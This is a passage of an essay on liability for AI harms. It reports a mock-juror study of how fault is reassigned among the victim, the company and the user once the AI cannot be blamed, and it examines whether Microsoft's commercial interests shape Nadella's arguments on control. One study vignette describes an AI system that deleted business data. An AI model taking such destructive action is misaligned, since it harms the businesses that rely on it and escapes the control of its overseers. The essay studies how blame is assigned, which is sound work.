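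*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how people assign blame. In the experiment, 199 American mock jurors each judged two short cases, such as a voice-cloning scam or an AI system that deleted business data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the company offering the AI, its user and the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

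About 36% of the participants whose answers passed the checks blamed the AI in at least one case. One participant gave the AI 65% of the blame for the deleted data and none to the company that offered it, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". The important question was who received the AI's share when participants had to reassign it.

Three participants began with the same verdict on a leaked manuscript, but revised it differently.

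| | Victim | Company offering the AI | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another increased every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third moved blame away from the company | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. That figure fell to 27% when Nguyen and colleagues allowed for people who had increased every share in proportion. Three-quarters of all the first verdicts gave the AI no blame, so most had no AI share to reassign. The cases were short written ones with no lawyers or deliberation, and they treated the company offering the AI as a single party, so they can't show how jurors would divide fault between Microsoft and a model maker.

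Even so, blame often moved downstream to people with less power to change the product. That is unfair to them and bad for prevention. A claims handler who fears blame may watch the assistant more closely, but can't retrain the model or fix the harness. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability, the rule in the EU's product liability directive, for companies or users that employ generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect the victim if responsibility were divided wrongly.

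Businesses show signs of the same mismatch internally. Two-thirds of the executives in IBM's survey were accountable for AI they didn't fully control. Kiteworks cites a survey by the password company 1Password in which 65% of respondents thought someone other than the person now held accountable should answer for harm caused by an AI agent.

### Microsoft's interest in the argument

Another objection to Nadella's division of responsibility, raised earlier, is that Microsoft sells the controls he recommends and would gain if models became interchangeable.

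Nadella's earlier essays support this suspicion. On 14 June 2026 he published "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", which drew more than 28 million views, according to IBTimes UK. In it he warned about a few models absorbing whole industries' expertise, and he also gave commercial advice. The Free Press Journal quotes him as writing that "the real opportunity is not in picking the best model". He wanted each company to build a "learning loop" on top of models, in which its people's knowledge and its AI systems improve each other.

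Nadella's July essay, "The Reverse Information Paradox", starts from a 1962 paper in which the economist Kenneth Arrow observed that a buyer can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it without paying. According to PPC Land, Nadella argued that AI reverses this. To get good results from a model, the customer has to reveal the knowledge that makes its business distinctive, so the buyer now gives valuable information away.

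In June, Nadella's concern was that the model maker could take the customer's share of the profits. In July it was that the maker could take the customer's know-how, and in October that the customer couldn't rely on the maker's assurances. Each time, his remedy was for the customer to own or control more of the software around the model. Microsoft sells cloud services, data storage and management tools for doing that. This pattern makes it hard to read the October essay as purely a response to the summer's incidents.

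An argument can be sound even when the person making it stands to benefit. *Nadella's Half-Drawn Ledger* calls the July essay's reasoning sound while pointing out how much Microsoft has at stake. It advises business customers to work out which parts of the argument would still hold if someone else made it.

Most of the October essay passes that test. In 1972, James Anderson, then advising the US Air Force, wanted permission checks kept outside the program. European legislators required a stop button for high-risk AI two years before Nadella called for an emergency brake. In the Air Canada case, a tribunal with no software to sell held the company responsible for its chatbot.

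His decision to set alignment aside is harder to justify. Someone with no control products to sell would probably want both safer models and better controls, because in the accident example the two together cost less than either alone. Microsoft's own interests conflict, however. It builds Copilot, which makes it the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model, and a weak rule that applied only to specialists would let OpenAI and Anthropic leave more of the safety work to Microsoft. But it also makes models, so it would gain from light duties on model makers.

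Some of Nadella's demands could cost Microsoft money. If his rule on legible reasoning applied to everyone, Microsoft would have to follow it when training its MAI models, even if a less legible method worked better. Disclosing incidents promptly would mean telling customers about more Copilot failures. Those demands are hard to explain by commercial interest, and customers can judge how serious he is about them by whether Microsoft meets them.
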